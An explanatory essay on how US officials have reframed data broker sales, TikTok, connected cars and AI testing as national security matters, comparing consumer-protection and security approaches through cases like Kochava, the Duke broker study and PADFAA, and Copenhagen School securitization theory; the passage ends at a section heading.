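# What Happens to AI Policy When Consumer Harms Are Reframed as Security Threats

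## One harm, two frames: the background

Officials can describe the same business practice in several ways, and their choice strongly affects which laws apply. A company that sells phone location records, for example, may be violating people's privacy and may also be helping a foreign intelligence service find soldiers. Since about 2019, the US government has come to treat data sales, foreign-owned apps and the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems as national security matters, after treating them mostly as questions of privacy, fairness or product safety. Such a change can bring in different agencies, disclosure practices and remedies.

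### A file of 3.6 billion locations

The sale of phone location records is the clearest example. In 2024 two German news organizations, netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, reported on a file of 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany, covering about two months at the end of 2023. The file came from Datastream Group, a data broker in Florida. Data brokers are companies that sell or share data about people without having collected it from them directly. Datastream had given away the file as a free sample to advertise a subscription, at around $14,000 a month, to a nearly live stream of locations from millions of phones worldwide.

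Such records come from ordinary apps. *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, by the netzpolitik.org reporters Meineck and Dachwitz, lists weather, navigation and dating apps as typical sources. The user accepts a privacy policy, the app passes GPS coordinates on for advertising, and brokers gather and resell them. The coordinates usually come with an advertising ID, a code unique to the phone, so a buyer can join points from many apps into one trail. The ID contains no name, but a buyer can identify the phone's owner fairly quickly from where it spends nights and weekdays. The reporters identified several people using little more than a telephone directory and social media pages. They could not establish which apps had supplied the data in the file. According to 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel*, Datastream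 later told a US senator that the data came from a Lithuanian firm, which denies supplying it.

For the people carrying the phones, this is a consumer harm. Their location trails show where they live and work, and whether they go to a hospital, a daycare center or a brothel. A lawyer at HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, warned that stalkers could use such data to find people. The users' consent is also doubtful. Under the European Union's general data protection law, consent is valid only if it is specific, informed and voluntary, and data protection experts do not think a passage deep in a privacy policy, covering hundreds of companies, meets that standard. Some of the device codes and timestamps in the file are wrong, and the true number of phones is probably lower than the roughly 11 million codes it contains.

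In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, had already gone to court on similar reasoning. The FTC (2022) announced in August 2022 that it was suing Kochava, an Idaho data broker, for selling location data from hundreds of millions of phones. It argued that buyers could use the data to follow people to reproductive health clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. The privacy group EPIC, in *FTC Sues Data Broker Kochava for Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2022), quoted the agency's list of the dangers: stigma, stalking, discrimination, job loss and physical violence. The FTC claimed that the sales were unfair. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Phone users' lack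 of knowledge mattered to the case because people cannot reasonably avoid harm from sales they do not know about.

The German file also held the movements of soldiers. *Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security* (Sherman, 2024) reviews the results of the investigation, which the magazine *Wired* joined. The reporters found up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons, and nearly 2,000 at Ramstein Air Base. They followed four devices from Ramstein to brothels, information a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. Nobody had hacked anything to get this data. Sherman, who researches the data trade, adds that a hostile buyer need not single out individuals, since hourly counts of phones are enough to show when a building is least guarded.

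On April 14, 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress in writing that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data to target or watch US personnel there. Senator Ron Wyden's office made the statement public in May in a press release, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said it was time to "start treating the adtech industry as a national security threat" (Satter, 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*). Central Command gave no details, and its wording covers surveillance as well as attack, so the statement does not establish that anyone has died because of a data sale. But the technique is known to work, because as early as 2016 a defense contractor used commercially available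 data to track special operations forces from their American bases to a staging post in Syria.

### The consumer frame, the security frame and securitization

Officials use the consumer frame when they describe a problem as a harm to buyers, users or data subjects (the people the data describe), so that consumer, privacy or product law applies. The injured party is a person, and the question is usually whether a company treated that person fairly.

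The security frame presents the same problem as a threat to the nation, so that security agencies and security law apply. The buyer's identity matters a great deal in this frame. A sale to a domestic advertiser and one to a Chinese front company may be equally intrusive for the phone's owner, but only the sale to the front company looks like a threat to the state.

German politicians used both frames within days of the Datastream story. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat on the committee that oversees the intelligence services, wanted rules on data sellers so that foreign services could not use the records in "hybrid warfare". Martina Renner of the Left Party wanted to ban the commercial trade in such data. A security argument can also lead to a remedy that protects everybody. Konstantin von Notz, a Green on the same committee as Kiesewetter, called the file a security problem but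 concluded that companies should neither collect nor sell data in this form.

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a person or body with authority declares that something's survival is under threat, and an audience must accept the claim before emergency measures become legitimate. The thing under threat, often the state, is called the "referent object". By this definition, Wyden's remark about the advertising industry was only an attempt at securitization. It would become securitization if Congress, the executive or the public accepted it and therefore allowed steps they would otherwise have refused.

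Much US policy falls somewhere in between. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page traces the department's rule on bulk data sales to a presidential declaration of national emergency, but it also shows that the department twice invited public comment before finishing the rule. Officials also don't always have to choose one frame. In December 2024 the FTC used consumer law to propose an order that would bar Gravy Analytics, a Virginia data broker, from selling data about visitors to certain sensitive places. The list included military installations as well as medical facilities, religious organizations and union offices. The order made an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses.

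### The agencies and their ordinary jobs

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. It investigates companies, sues them or settles, and publishes its complaints and orders. It has no national security mission and no special access to secrets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does related work for financial products such as loans, credit cards and credit reports. In February 2024, President Joe Biden signed an order on bulk data sales that directed the bureau to use its existing consumer protection powers and the Justice Department to write a new rule.

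Within the Justice Department, that job went to the National Security Division, whose lawyers ordinarily handle espionage, terrorism and foreign investment cases. The Commerce Department promotes American business, controls sensitive exports and, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops technical standards. It also houses the government's small AI testing unit, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The unit has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported.

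The National Security Agency (NSA) works mostly in secret, intercepting foreign communications and helping defend the government's most sensitive networks. Giving it a role in AI policy is therefore a bigger change than moving work between two civilian offices would be. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* stresses that NIST and CAISI are public-facing civilian bodies.

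Intelligence agencies also buy data on the commercial market. In a January 2022 report, a panel convened by the director of national intelligence warned of both privacy harms and counterintelligence risks from data that anyone can buy. The panel also wrote that the agencies would be at a "significant disadvantage" if they lost access to certain datasets, according to CBS News' *U.S. intelligence acquires "significant amount" of Americans' personal data* (2023). The agencies therefore have reason to keep data away from foreign rivals while keeping the market open for themselves.

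### Who acts, what is disclosed, what remedy follows

Three questions make it possible to compare cases that otherwise have little in common: who acts, what is disclosed, and what remedy follows.

The FTC sued Kochava in a case whose allegations anyone could read, and the remedy came nearly four years later, in May 2026. Under the settlement, Kochava and its subsidiary may not sell sensitive location data unless the person has expressly consented and the data serves something that person asked for. People can also request the names of businesses that bought their data. A commentator for the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the order's definition of consent also deals with manipulative interfaces. The order protects anyone whose phone appears in the data, soldier or not, but it binds only one company and its subsidiary in a market of thousands of companies.

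The technology offices of the armed services handled the military's response, which was disclosed mainly because a senator kept asking. Replies that Wyden and Harrigan (2026) attached to a letter of September 4 show that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command now disable advertising IDs on official devices, though the Air Force finished doing so only in July 2026. The settings don't cover personal phones, which the two lawmakers suspect may be the source of location data still on sale from military sites. A privacy specialist warned in The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices* that apps might identify even official devices by combining technical details with network data. Civilians gain nothing from these settings, but judging the security frame by them is a little unfair, because the services were acting as employers looking after their own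 staff, whereas the Justice Department's rule regulates the sellers.

### Events from 2019 to December 2026

- February 2019: the FTC settles with Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, for $5.7 million over children's data.
- May 2019: President Donald Trump declares a national emergency over foreign adversaries and US information technology.
- August 2022: the FTC sues Kochava.
- June 2023: the director of national intelligence releases the panel's report on purchasable data.
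- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- February 2024: Biden orders the Justice Department to restrict bulk data sales to "countries of concern".
- April 2024: Congress passes the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA) and a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market.
- January 2025: the Supreme Court upholds the TikTok law, and days later Trump rescinds Biden's AI order.
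- April 2025: the Justice Department's bulk data rule takes effect.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- April 2026: Central Command tells Congress about the targeting reports.
- May 2026: the FTC settles with Kochava.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409) on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.
- June 2026: the Supreme Court, 8–1, backs federal fines on AT&T and Verizon over customers' location data, as Techdirt reported.
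- August 2026: the White House completes a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- September 2026: Wyden publishes the armed services' replies on advertising IDs.
- November 2026: the Associated Press reports that the AI testing center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, a story that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried.

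### Issues that changed frames, and one that did not

Data sales, apps, car data and the remit of the AI safety institutes have all been reframed as security matters, though to different degrees. Data sales are the clearest case, since the FTC was suing brokers under consumer law before the Justice Department wrote its rule. TikTok faced a children's privacy case before it faced a national security law. For cars, the consumer and security actions came almost together. Sherman lists carmakers among the companies trying to make money from drivers' locations. That practice led the FTC to act against General Motors in January 2025, and in the same week the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

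The institutes are a less clear example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "an apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But both institutes had worked on cyber and weapons risks under their old names, so security went from being part of their work to most of it.

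AI that finds software flaws belongs in a separate category. A model that can discover an unknown weakness in a hospital's or a bank's systems can help defenders repair it or attackers break in, and governments treated this as a security question from the outset. Under EO 14409, the NSA leads the work on classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability, which officials use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also describes a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department, where companies and officials would verify software flaws and coordinate repairs.

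These arrangements are good evidence of how the security route works, including who gets a seat, how much stays classified, and how far the government relies on volunteers. The effect of reframing is hard to judge from them because no consumer agency was handling the problem beforehand, which leaves no earlier treatment for comparison. The personal data that developers scrape from the web to train the same models would fit naturally in the consumer frame, but Trump's order does not address it.

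## The case for: the security frame gets protection that consumer law did not

Defenders of the security frame mainly point to its results. Data brokers were selling Americans' personal details to almost any buyer, and for years neither Congress nor the consumer agencies ended the trade. Officials with national security powers then took about a year to bar brokers from selling bulk sensitive data to six countries. Justice Department officials and members of Congress from both parties make this case. Few of them oppose a general privacy law, and several have spent years trying to pass one, but they think partial protection now is better than a complete law that never passes.

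### The Duke University study

The argument depends on showing that a foreign government could buy the data. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) reports a 12-month study of how hard that would be, funded by the US Military Academy at West Point. The researchers started with the registries that Vermont and California require data brokers to join. Their program searched 533 of the listed websites and found the word "military" more than 7,000 times. Some hits were marketing blogs, but others were titles of files for sale, such as "Hard Core Military Families". The two states run these registries to protect consumers, so consumer law helped produce some of the best evidence for the security case.

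The researchers then contacted 12 brokers and bought from three. They approached those three first from an American web address and later from one ending in .asia, with a website and internet connection in Singapore. They gave only first names, said truthfully that they were doing market research, and mentioned Duke only if someone asked. Every file they bought included people's names and contact details.

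| Web address | Broker | People in the file | Other contents | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .org | 3 | 5,000 active-duty personnel | Branch or agency | $0.20 |
| .org | 3 | 5,000 friends and relatives of personnel | None | $0.20 |
| .org | 3 | 15,000 military personnel | Checkboxes for 15 health conditions | about $0.22 |
| .org | 4 | 5,000 active-duty personnel | None | $0.125 |
| .org | 6 | 4,951 active-duty personnel in and around Washington | Politics, religion, net worth, credit rating | $0.213 |
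| .asia | 3 | 5,000 personnel and veterans in and around Washington | None | $0.32 |
| .asia | 4 | 5,000 personnel and veterans | Marital status, home value, interest in gambling | $0.12 |
| .asia | 6 | 5,048 personnel and veterans near three bases and Washington | Religion, net worth, credit rating, children's ages | $0.25 |

The file that flagged an interest in gambling cost about $600 in all. The researchers did not buy location data, though brokers offered it.

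Some brokers did check their customers. Two refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, and one location broker would not supply data around military sites. But Broker 6 never asked the researchers who they were, and Broker 4 told them they could skip its identity check if they paid by wire transfer instead of credit card, which they did. When they came back from the .asia address, a representative of Broker 4 objected that the company could not vet them, but it withheld only income and credit data and sold them the rest (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023, *Data Brokers, Military Personnel, and National Security Risks*).

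The purchases are stronger evidence about careless sellers than about real spies. The wire payments were labeled as coming through Duke, and the .asia website stated the university connection, so a seller who looked would have found an American university. The researchers have no sign that any broker looked at the website. The team also contacted only 12 companies in an industry of thousands, and chose them partly because they advertised this kind of data. Still, a foreign intelligence service could set up a customer that looked equally harmless, and the checks made by the brokers who sold would not have caught it.

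There is separate evidence that foreign governments want such records. Sherman told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the Chinese military hacked Equifax, a credit reporting agency that also sells data, in 2017. In an April 2025 press release, reposted by Dissent (2025) in *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans’ Sensitive Data*, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, asked why an adversary would bother with hacking "when you can just buy it on the open market". A year later, Central Command reported to Congress that adversaries were exploiting commercial location data, which strengthened his point.

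### The privacy bills that stalled

Sherman and colleagues called a comprehensive privacy law the most effective step, with security controls as a supplement. They cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 as a model. That bill would generally have stopped companies from transferring personal data without a person's express consent, and it would have set up a central registry where people could opt out of some sales of their data. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it, but Congress never passed it.

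Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the committee, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Her Senate partner was Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who had helped to stop Rodgers's previous privacy bill, according to The Washington Times (2024). The committee planned to debate and vote on the bill on June 27, 2024, but a staff member announced the cancellation as members and observers were entering the room, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Axios (2024) attributed the collapse to attacks from House leaders and industry. The main sticking point was a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies themselves, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*. The bill collapsed even though its sponsors had already cut provisions on civil rights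 and algorithmic decisions from the latest draft.

Two years later the House was still holding hearings. On June 3, 2026, witnesses argued over a Republican draft privacy bill that its supporters presented as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Supporters described it as an extension of the nearly two dozen state laws already in place, while opponents thought it favored companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. States have passed consumer privacy laws even though Congress has stalled. Sherman and colleagues object that state laws leave people elsewhere uncovered, and that a right to opt out, like California's, does little for someone who doesn't know a broker has their data.

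Child safety has also moved Congress a little. Later in June 2026, senior House members agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill that included privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). An agreement among committee leaders is far from a law, but it suggests that lawmakers of both parties can agree on data brokers without a foreign threat.

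### The consumer bureau's withdrawn rule

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed applying an existing law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, to many data brokers. The Act already controls how credit bureaus handle people's files. Under the proposal, a company selling data on someone's income, credit score, credit history or debt payments would have counted as a "consumer reporting agency", whatever the buyer wanted the data for. It would have had to meet accuracy standards, let people see their information, and guard against misuse. The proposal also covered names, addresses and ages that agencies collect for credit reports, which would have made it harder for a stalker to buy a victim's new address. Companies relying on a person's consent to obtain or share their credit report would have needed a separate, explicit authorization.

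On May 15, 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew the proposal. He wrote in the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025) that a rule was "not necessary or appropriate at this time". The notice cites the bureau's changed policy objectives, a new reading of the 1970 act that the bureau was still revising, and commenters' doubts about the bureau's legal authority. CDIA (2025), the consumer data industry's trade association, welcomed the decision and noted that it had raised the same concerns. EPIC (2025) condemned it, citing threats to national security as well as fraud and danger to survivors of domestic violence.

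### How the security measures got through

The security measures moved much faster. On February 28, 2024, Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which told the Justice Department to restrict bulk data sales. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions in response to an extraordinary foreign threat, so Congress did not have to vote. The department immediately asked for comments on an outline of the rule, published a full draft in October, and issued the final rule in the last week of December, ten months after the order. It received about 140 comments and changed some deadlines, thresholds and definitions in response, according to the department's fact sheet.

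Officials argued in that fact sheet that earlier laws had left "a significant and increasingly urgent gap" in the government's national security powers. To show that both parties shared this concern, they cited the first Trump administration's 2017 national security strategy, the Biden administration's 2022 strategy, and a bipartisan House report on the Chinese Communist Party. Biden's order expanded the emergency that Trump had declared in 2019.

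On March 19, 2024, three weeks after Biden's order, the House debated PADFAA, the bill to stop data brokers passing sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The committee had approved it 50–0. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the Duke purchases, according to the Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024* (2024). He said that the best response to data brokers was a national privacy law, but that "we must do what we can now". He added that the Justice Department and the FBI were among the agencies that had told the committee it needed to act. The House passed the bill 414–0 the next day, and it became law in April as part of a larger package, the 21st Century Peace Through Strength Act.

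The new administration then kept the Justice Department's rule, which took effect on April 8, 2025. Three days later the department published a compliance guide and answers to more than 100 questions, and presented the program as delivering on Trump's own promises. It did promise companies acting in good faith that it would not prioritize civil penalties for the first 90 days. But five weeks after the rule took effect, the same administration dropped the CFPB's proposal, which the bureau had described in 2024 as part of the same government-wide effort to protect sensitive data. The comparison is one of the best pieces of evidence for the security frame, though it isn't perfect, because the Justice Department's rule was already final when the government changed hands and agencies can abandon a proposal like the CFPB's much more easily than they can repeal a rule.

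### Was it quick only because it asked for less?

Industry may have had less to lose from PADFAA than from the American Privacy Rights Act. Under PADFAA, a broker can give up customers in four countries and keep nearly all its business at home. The privacy bill would have exposed it to lawsuits from the people in its files. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for privacy, recommended PADFAA to the House as a "small and targeted change to an otherwise free market".

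The CFPB proposal suggests that the narrow target of the Justice Department's rule helped it survive at least as much as the appeal to security did. The bureau also appealed to national security. Its press release promised to stop sales to "scammers, stalkers, and spies" and put foreign surveillance first in its list of dangers. Rohit Chopra, the director at the time, said that brokers' practices "undermine America's national security". The proposal, which would have changed how American brokers deal with American customers, still failed. This is only one case, and the government changed partway through, so it cannot settle the matter.

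Defenders can admit most of this. The Justice Department's rule does subject companies to audits, record-keeping duties and possible criminal penalties. And if Congress will pass only the narrow part of a remedy, they would say, it should pass that part. A narrow law may take the pressure off Congress to pass a broad one, but Rodgers and Pallone plainly did not intend that. When the House approved the package, they said that "there is still work to be done" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chair Rodgers and Ranking Member Pallone Applaud Passage of H.R. 7520*). Their privacy bill collapsed two months after PADFAA became law, but its opponents were fighting over lawsuits and the state of the draft, and the 2022 bill had failed without any narrower law to take its place. Nothing in this history shows that PADFAA kept Congress from passing a privacy law.

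### Was the House voting for privacy or against China?

The timing suggests that feeling against China helped the data bill a great deal. A week earlier, the House had voted to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sell the app, and Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks to Prevent China’s Access to American Personal Data* (2024) described the data bill as building on that vote. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, told the House that the bill "piggybacks off our efforts to decouple TikTok from the Chinese Communist Party". Its definition of foreign control parallels the one in the TikTok bill. In June 2022, Wyden and four other senators, from both parties, had introduced legislation to keep Americans' data from hostile foreign governments, but it did not become law despite its security argument and Republican sponsors. Security language alone was evidently not enough in 2022, and the fight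 over TikTok probably added the support that the later bill needed.

But concern about China alone doesn't explain the vote counts. Sixty-five members had opposed the TikTok bill, and no member voted against PADFAA. Some of that difference may be because forcing the sale of a social media app raises free speech concerns that limiting data brokers does not. The speeches also suggest that members had more than one motive. Rodgers, Pallone, Bilirakis, Walberg and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, all called for broader privacy protections. Schakowsky warned that Americans' data, particularly children's, was already at risk, and said "we have to go a step further".

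The law bars brokers from selling a soldier's address to a Chinese company, regardless of why members voted for it. Their motives matter more for predicting what Congress will do next. Members who cared mainly about privacy would presumably have gone on to restrict sales to American buyers, but the law already gave those who cared mainly about China what they wanted. By June 2026 the House had still not passed a general privacy law, which suggests that the House as a whole cared mainly about China, whatever the sponsors felt.

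### Extending the argument to AI training data

Dagher (2026) extends the same reasoning to AI companies in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published by Lawfare on September 8. The article starts from the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. AI developers need advanced chips and training data. The United States restricts chip sales to China, but according to Dagher policymakers "completely ignore" the companies that supply the data. These companies, which include Surge AI and Mercor, now work directly with AI laboratories to build specialized training material, in addition to collecting text from the web. Dagher wants officials to use existing law to stop sales of this data to Chinese laboratories, which would let them act without waiting for Congress, as emergency powers did in 2024.

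The six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarizes. That figure covers a broad category of work. There is no separate estimate for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the money goes to the most valuable material. The official line in Beijing is that Washington is overreacting. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, points out that one of the American firms earned only about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue in China. That small share also means the firm could stop selling there at little cost.

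The analogy with data brokers is only partial. Brokers sell facts about people who never agreed to the sale, whereas training data often consists of work that experts produce for pay. No consumer agency had tried and failed to stop sales of training data, so this is not a case of the security frame succeeding where consumer law did not. The concern has also shifted from protecting soldiers' personal data to protecting America's lead over China in AI. The Justice Department's rule offers no easy legal route, since it does not count proprietary information unrelated to an individual as sensitive personal data. The argument for restricting the sales therefore depends on how much they help Chinese laboratories, which the spending estimate does not measure.

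Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who formerly chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to use government contracts to apply pressure, which would not depend on a new restriction. A company that works for Washington "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company", he told the New York Post (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). By late October another report on the sales was circulating, and Christensen (2026) covered it for the conservative site Townhall in *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*. On December 5 Scale AI, one of the largest data suppliers, restated its policy of not selling to Chinese laboratories and called training data a "strategic asset". The company has turned down revenue because of the policy, according to *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026). It also sells to the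 US military, so a rule that made its competitors choose between the Pentagon and China would probably help its business.

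## The case against: security politics escapes ordinary checks

Scale AI would gain if officials accepted its description of training data as a strategic asset. Critics of the security frame distrust such claims because people who accept them tend to grant powers, secrecy or favors they would otherwise refuse. The critics draw mostly on securitization theory, which scholars in Copenhagen developed in the late 1980s, largely by studying how the communist governments of Eastern Europe used the word "security". Others have since applied the theory to the internet and AI.

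### Security as a speech act

During the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend the idea of security from armies and borders to poverty, the environment and human rights. Most assumed that more security is always better. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that this was a mistake. A concept of security that covers every human need no longer distinguishes security issues from other issues. Because of its history, the word also still makes people think of a state defending itself against an enemy.

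Wæver's main idea comes from the philosophy of language. Philosophers call a bet, a promise or a wedding vow a speech act, because saying the words changes the situation instead of describing it. In Wæver's account, an official who calls a development a security problem is also performing a speech act, claiming a special right to stop it by any means the state thinks necessary.

The right is special because a security problem, in this sense, is supposed to be one that could end a state's ability to govern itself, after which no other political question would matter. Leaders can therefore insist on dealing with it first. They also decide which problems qualify, and Wæver compares opposing them to playing a game against someone who can rewrite the rules.

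In 1998 Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The referent object can be the state, but according to Critical Legal Thinking it can also be a religious community, an industry or even an animal species, provided people accept its claim to survive. The audience may be the whole public or only other members of the elite. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker, or "securitizing actor", has made only a "securitizing move".

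The book also sorts issues by whether governments ignore them, handle them through public debate, budgets and ordinary law, or securitize them. Officials move faster on securitized issues and may break rules that normally bind them. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, quote the book's test, which is whether the argument makes people "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". The exceptional measures can include war, secrecy, mass surveillance or the suspension of civil rights. Critical Legal Thinking notes that governments have done all of these things in the name of fighting terrorists, although traffic accidents kill many more people every year.

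The US data measures are a borderline case by this test. Biden's emergency powers came from a statute, and a strict reader of the 1998 book would probably call PADFAA ordinary lawmaking.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver developed these ideas by studying Europe between 1960 and 1990. Eastern governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the regime. They could always respond with repression, if necessary "with the help of friends with tanks", so Western politicians who wanted change had to avoid giving them an excuse for it. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, therefore tried to reassure the Eastern regimes, expecting that governments with less to fear would find it harder to treat travel, trade and human rights as threats.

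Desecuritization means moving an issue out of security treatment and back into ordinary politics. Wæver sums up the program as "less security, more politics!", and the 1998 book calls it the best long-term option. The argument applies even when leaders are honest. A state with a security problem is still organizing its affairs around a threat, whether or not it responds. Wæver preferred a condition in which people no longer think of the issue as a security matter.

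The essay then asks whether it would help to call environmental damage a security problem, as activists and James Baker, the US secretary of state, had begun to do. The label attracts attention and money. Wæver still thought it a poor choice, and collected objections from several scholars:

- Security is a contest between hostile wills, but nobody usually intends to damage the environment.
- Security thinking gives the problem to central state agencies, which are often badly placed to solve it.
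- It divides the world into "us" and "them" and looks for danger abroad, so people overlook their own part in the problem.
- It defends things as they are, whether or not they deserve defending.

Buzan's alternative was to make producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs.

The objection about looking abroad applies to the data trade. Officials who describe it as a foreign threat direct attention to buyers in Beijing or Moscow and away from the American apps and brokers that collect the records. The objection about hostile intent is weaker here. A foreign intelligence service that buys soldiers' location trails intends harm, and Central Command's threat reports suggest that such buyers exist. The brokers, though, are more like polluters, who cause harm without intending it. One sold files to the Duke researchers without asking who they were.

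If a security problem is whatever elites say it is, Wæver's theory also offers no way to tell a false alarm from a real threat. Mainstream security scholars complain that the Copenhagen School does not take real threats seriously enough. For a soldier whose phone reveals a base's location, whether the threat reports are true matters more than who announced them. Wæver answers that the security label remains a political choice even when the problem is serious, because officials still have to decide whether treating it as a matter of threat and defense is the best approach. That is reasonable, but it means critics who use the theory must also show that some other approach would work.

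### Computer security becomes national security

Computer security was reframed as a national security issue well before data brokers were. Nissenbaum (2005), in *Where Computer Security Meets National Security*, distinguishes two conceptions of computer security, and Brey (2007), in *Ethical Aspects of Information Security and Privacy*, explains how they differ. Engineers want to protect machines and keep data confidential, intact and available, on behalf of the people and organizations that own or use the systems. "Cybersecurity", in Nissenbaum's sense, protects the nation's interests. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, officials stretched it to cover viruses, internet crime, online child pornography and racist websites.

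The two conceptions can lead to opposite advice. An engineer tries to keep every intruder out, while a security agency may want a way in for itself. Brey points out that some steps governments took or attempted after 2001, such as making telephone companies store call records for the police and outlawing certain kinds of encryption, make computers less secure against the government. The market for personal data involves the same conflict. A ban on selling location records would protect phone owners from foreign spies, but it would also end the purchases that American intelligence agencies say they need.

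Companies can gain from the security conception too. Nissenbaum traces it partly to corporate owners of intellectual property, and Hansen and Nissenbaum add that security language strengthened these owners' calls to prosecute cybercrime and limit anonymity online. Copyright holders had wanted these measures for commercial reasons.

### Total threats, careless users and experts

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) did not give hacking a place of its own in its theory, because hacking appeared to have no effects on other areas of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum considered this out of date by 2009. By then the United States had a national strategy for cyberspace and NATO was backing a cyber defense center in Estonia. They describe how officials and experts had made the case for treating cyber threats as a security issue.

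Part of the method is to make the threat look total, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call hypersecuritization. In such scenarios, one computer failure sets off another until banks, transport and armies all stop working. In the scenario for a 1996 exercise by the research organization RAND, Russians looted Western banks by computer while planes and trains crashed and air bases lost power. No disaster on that scale had happened when Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote, so people could accuse the forecasters of exaggerating. But nobody could show that the forecasts were wrong, and ignoring them looked reckless.

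Officials also connect the large threat to small, familiar ones. Someone who has had a credit card number stolen will find it easier to believe that foreigners could empty a bank. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this an everyday security practice, and one of their examples is OnGuard Online, an advice website the FTC set up with the Department of Homeland Security and other partners. The site warned users that sharing files might let in a virus. People online, whom the consumer frame treats as potential victims of a company, also become weak points in the nation's defenses under the security frame. FBI officials suggested licensing computer owners the way drivers are licensed.

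Finally, officials may present the subject as a technical one for experts, who seem to be above politics. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this technification, and they warn against confusing it with desecuritization, which requires a return to open argument. An issue that passes from generals to engineers may sound less alarming, but the public still has no say in it. The classified hacking benchmarks under EO 14409 are a current example. They look like neutral measurement, but officials use them to decide which AI models get special treatment.

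Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their account on Estonia. In 2007 its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, and many members of the country's Russian minority protested. Attackers then overloaded and took down the websites of the president, the parliament, news organizations and the two largest banks. The defense minister called it a national security situation, and the *New York Times* called it the first real war in cyberspace. But NATO did not regard cyberattacks as clear military action, investigators could not trace the attacks to the Russian state, and nobody had died. NATO still adopted a cyber defense policy over the following year, so Hansen and Nissenbaum count the episode as a partial success for the Estonian officials. Those officials had also called the hackers terrorists, and international coverage hardly mentioned the complaints of Russian-speaking Estonians.

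### Disputes among the theorists

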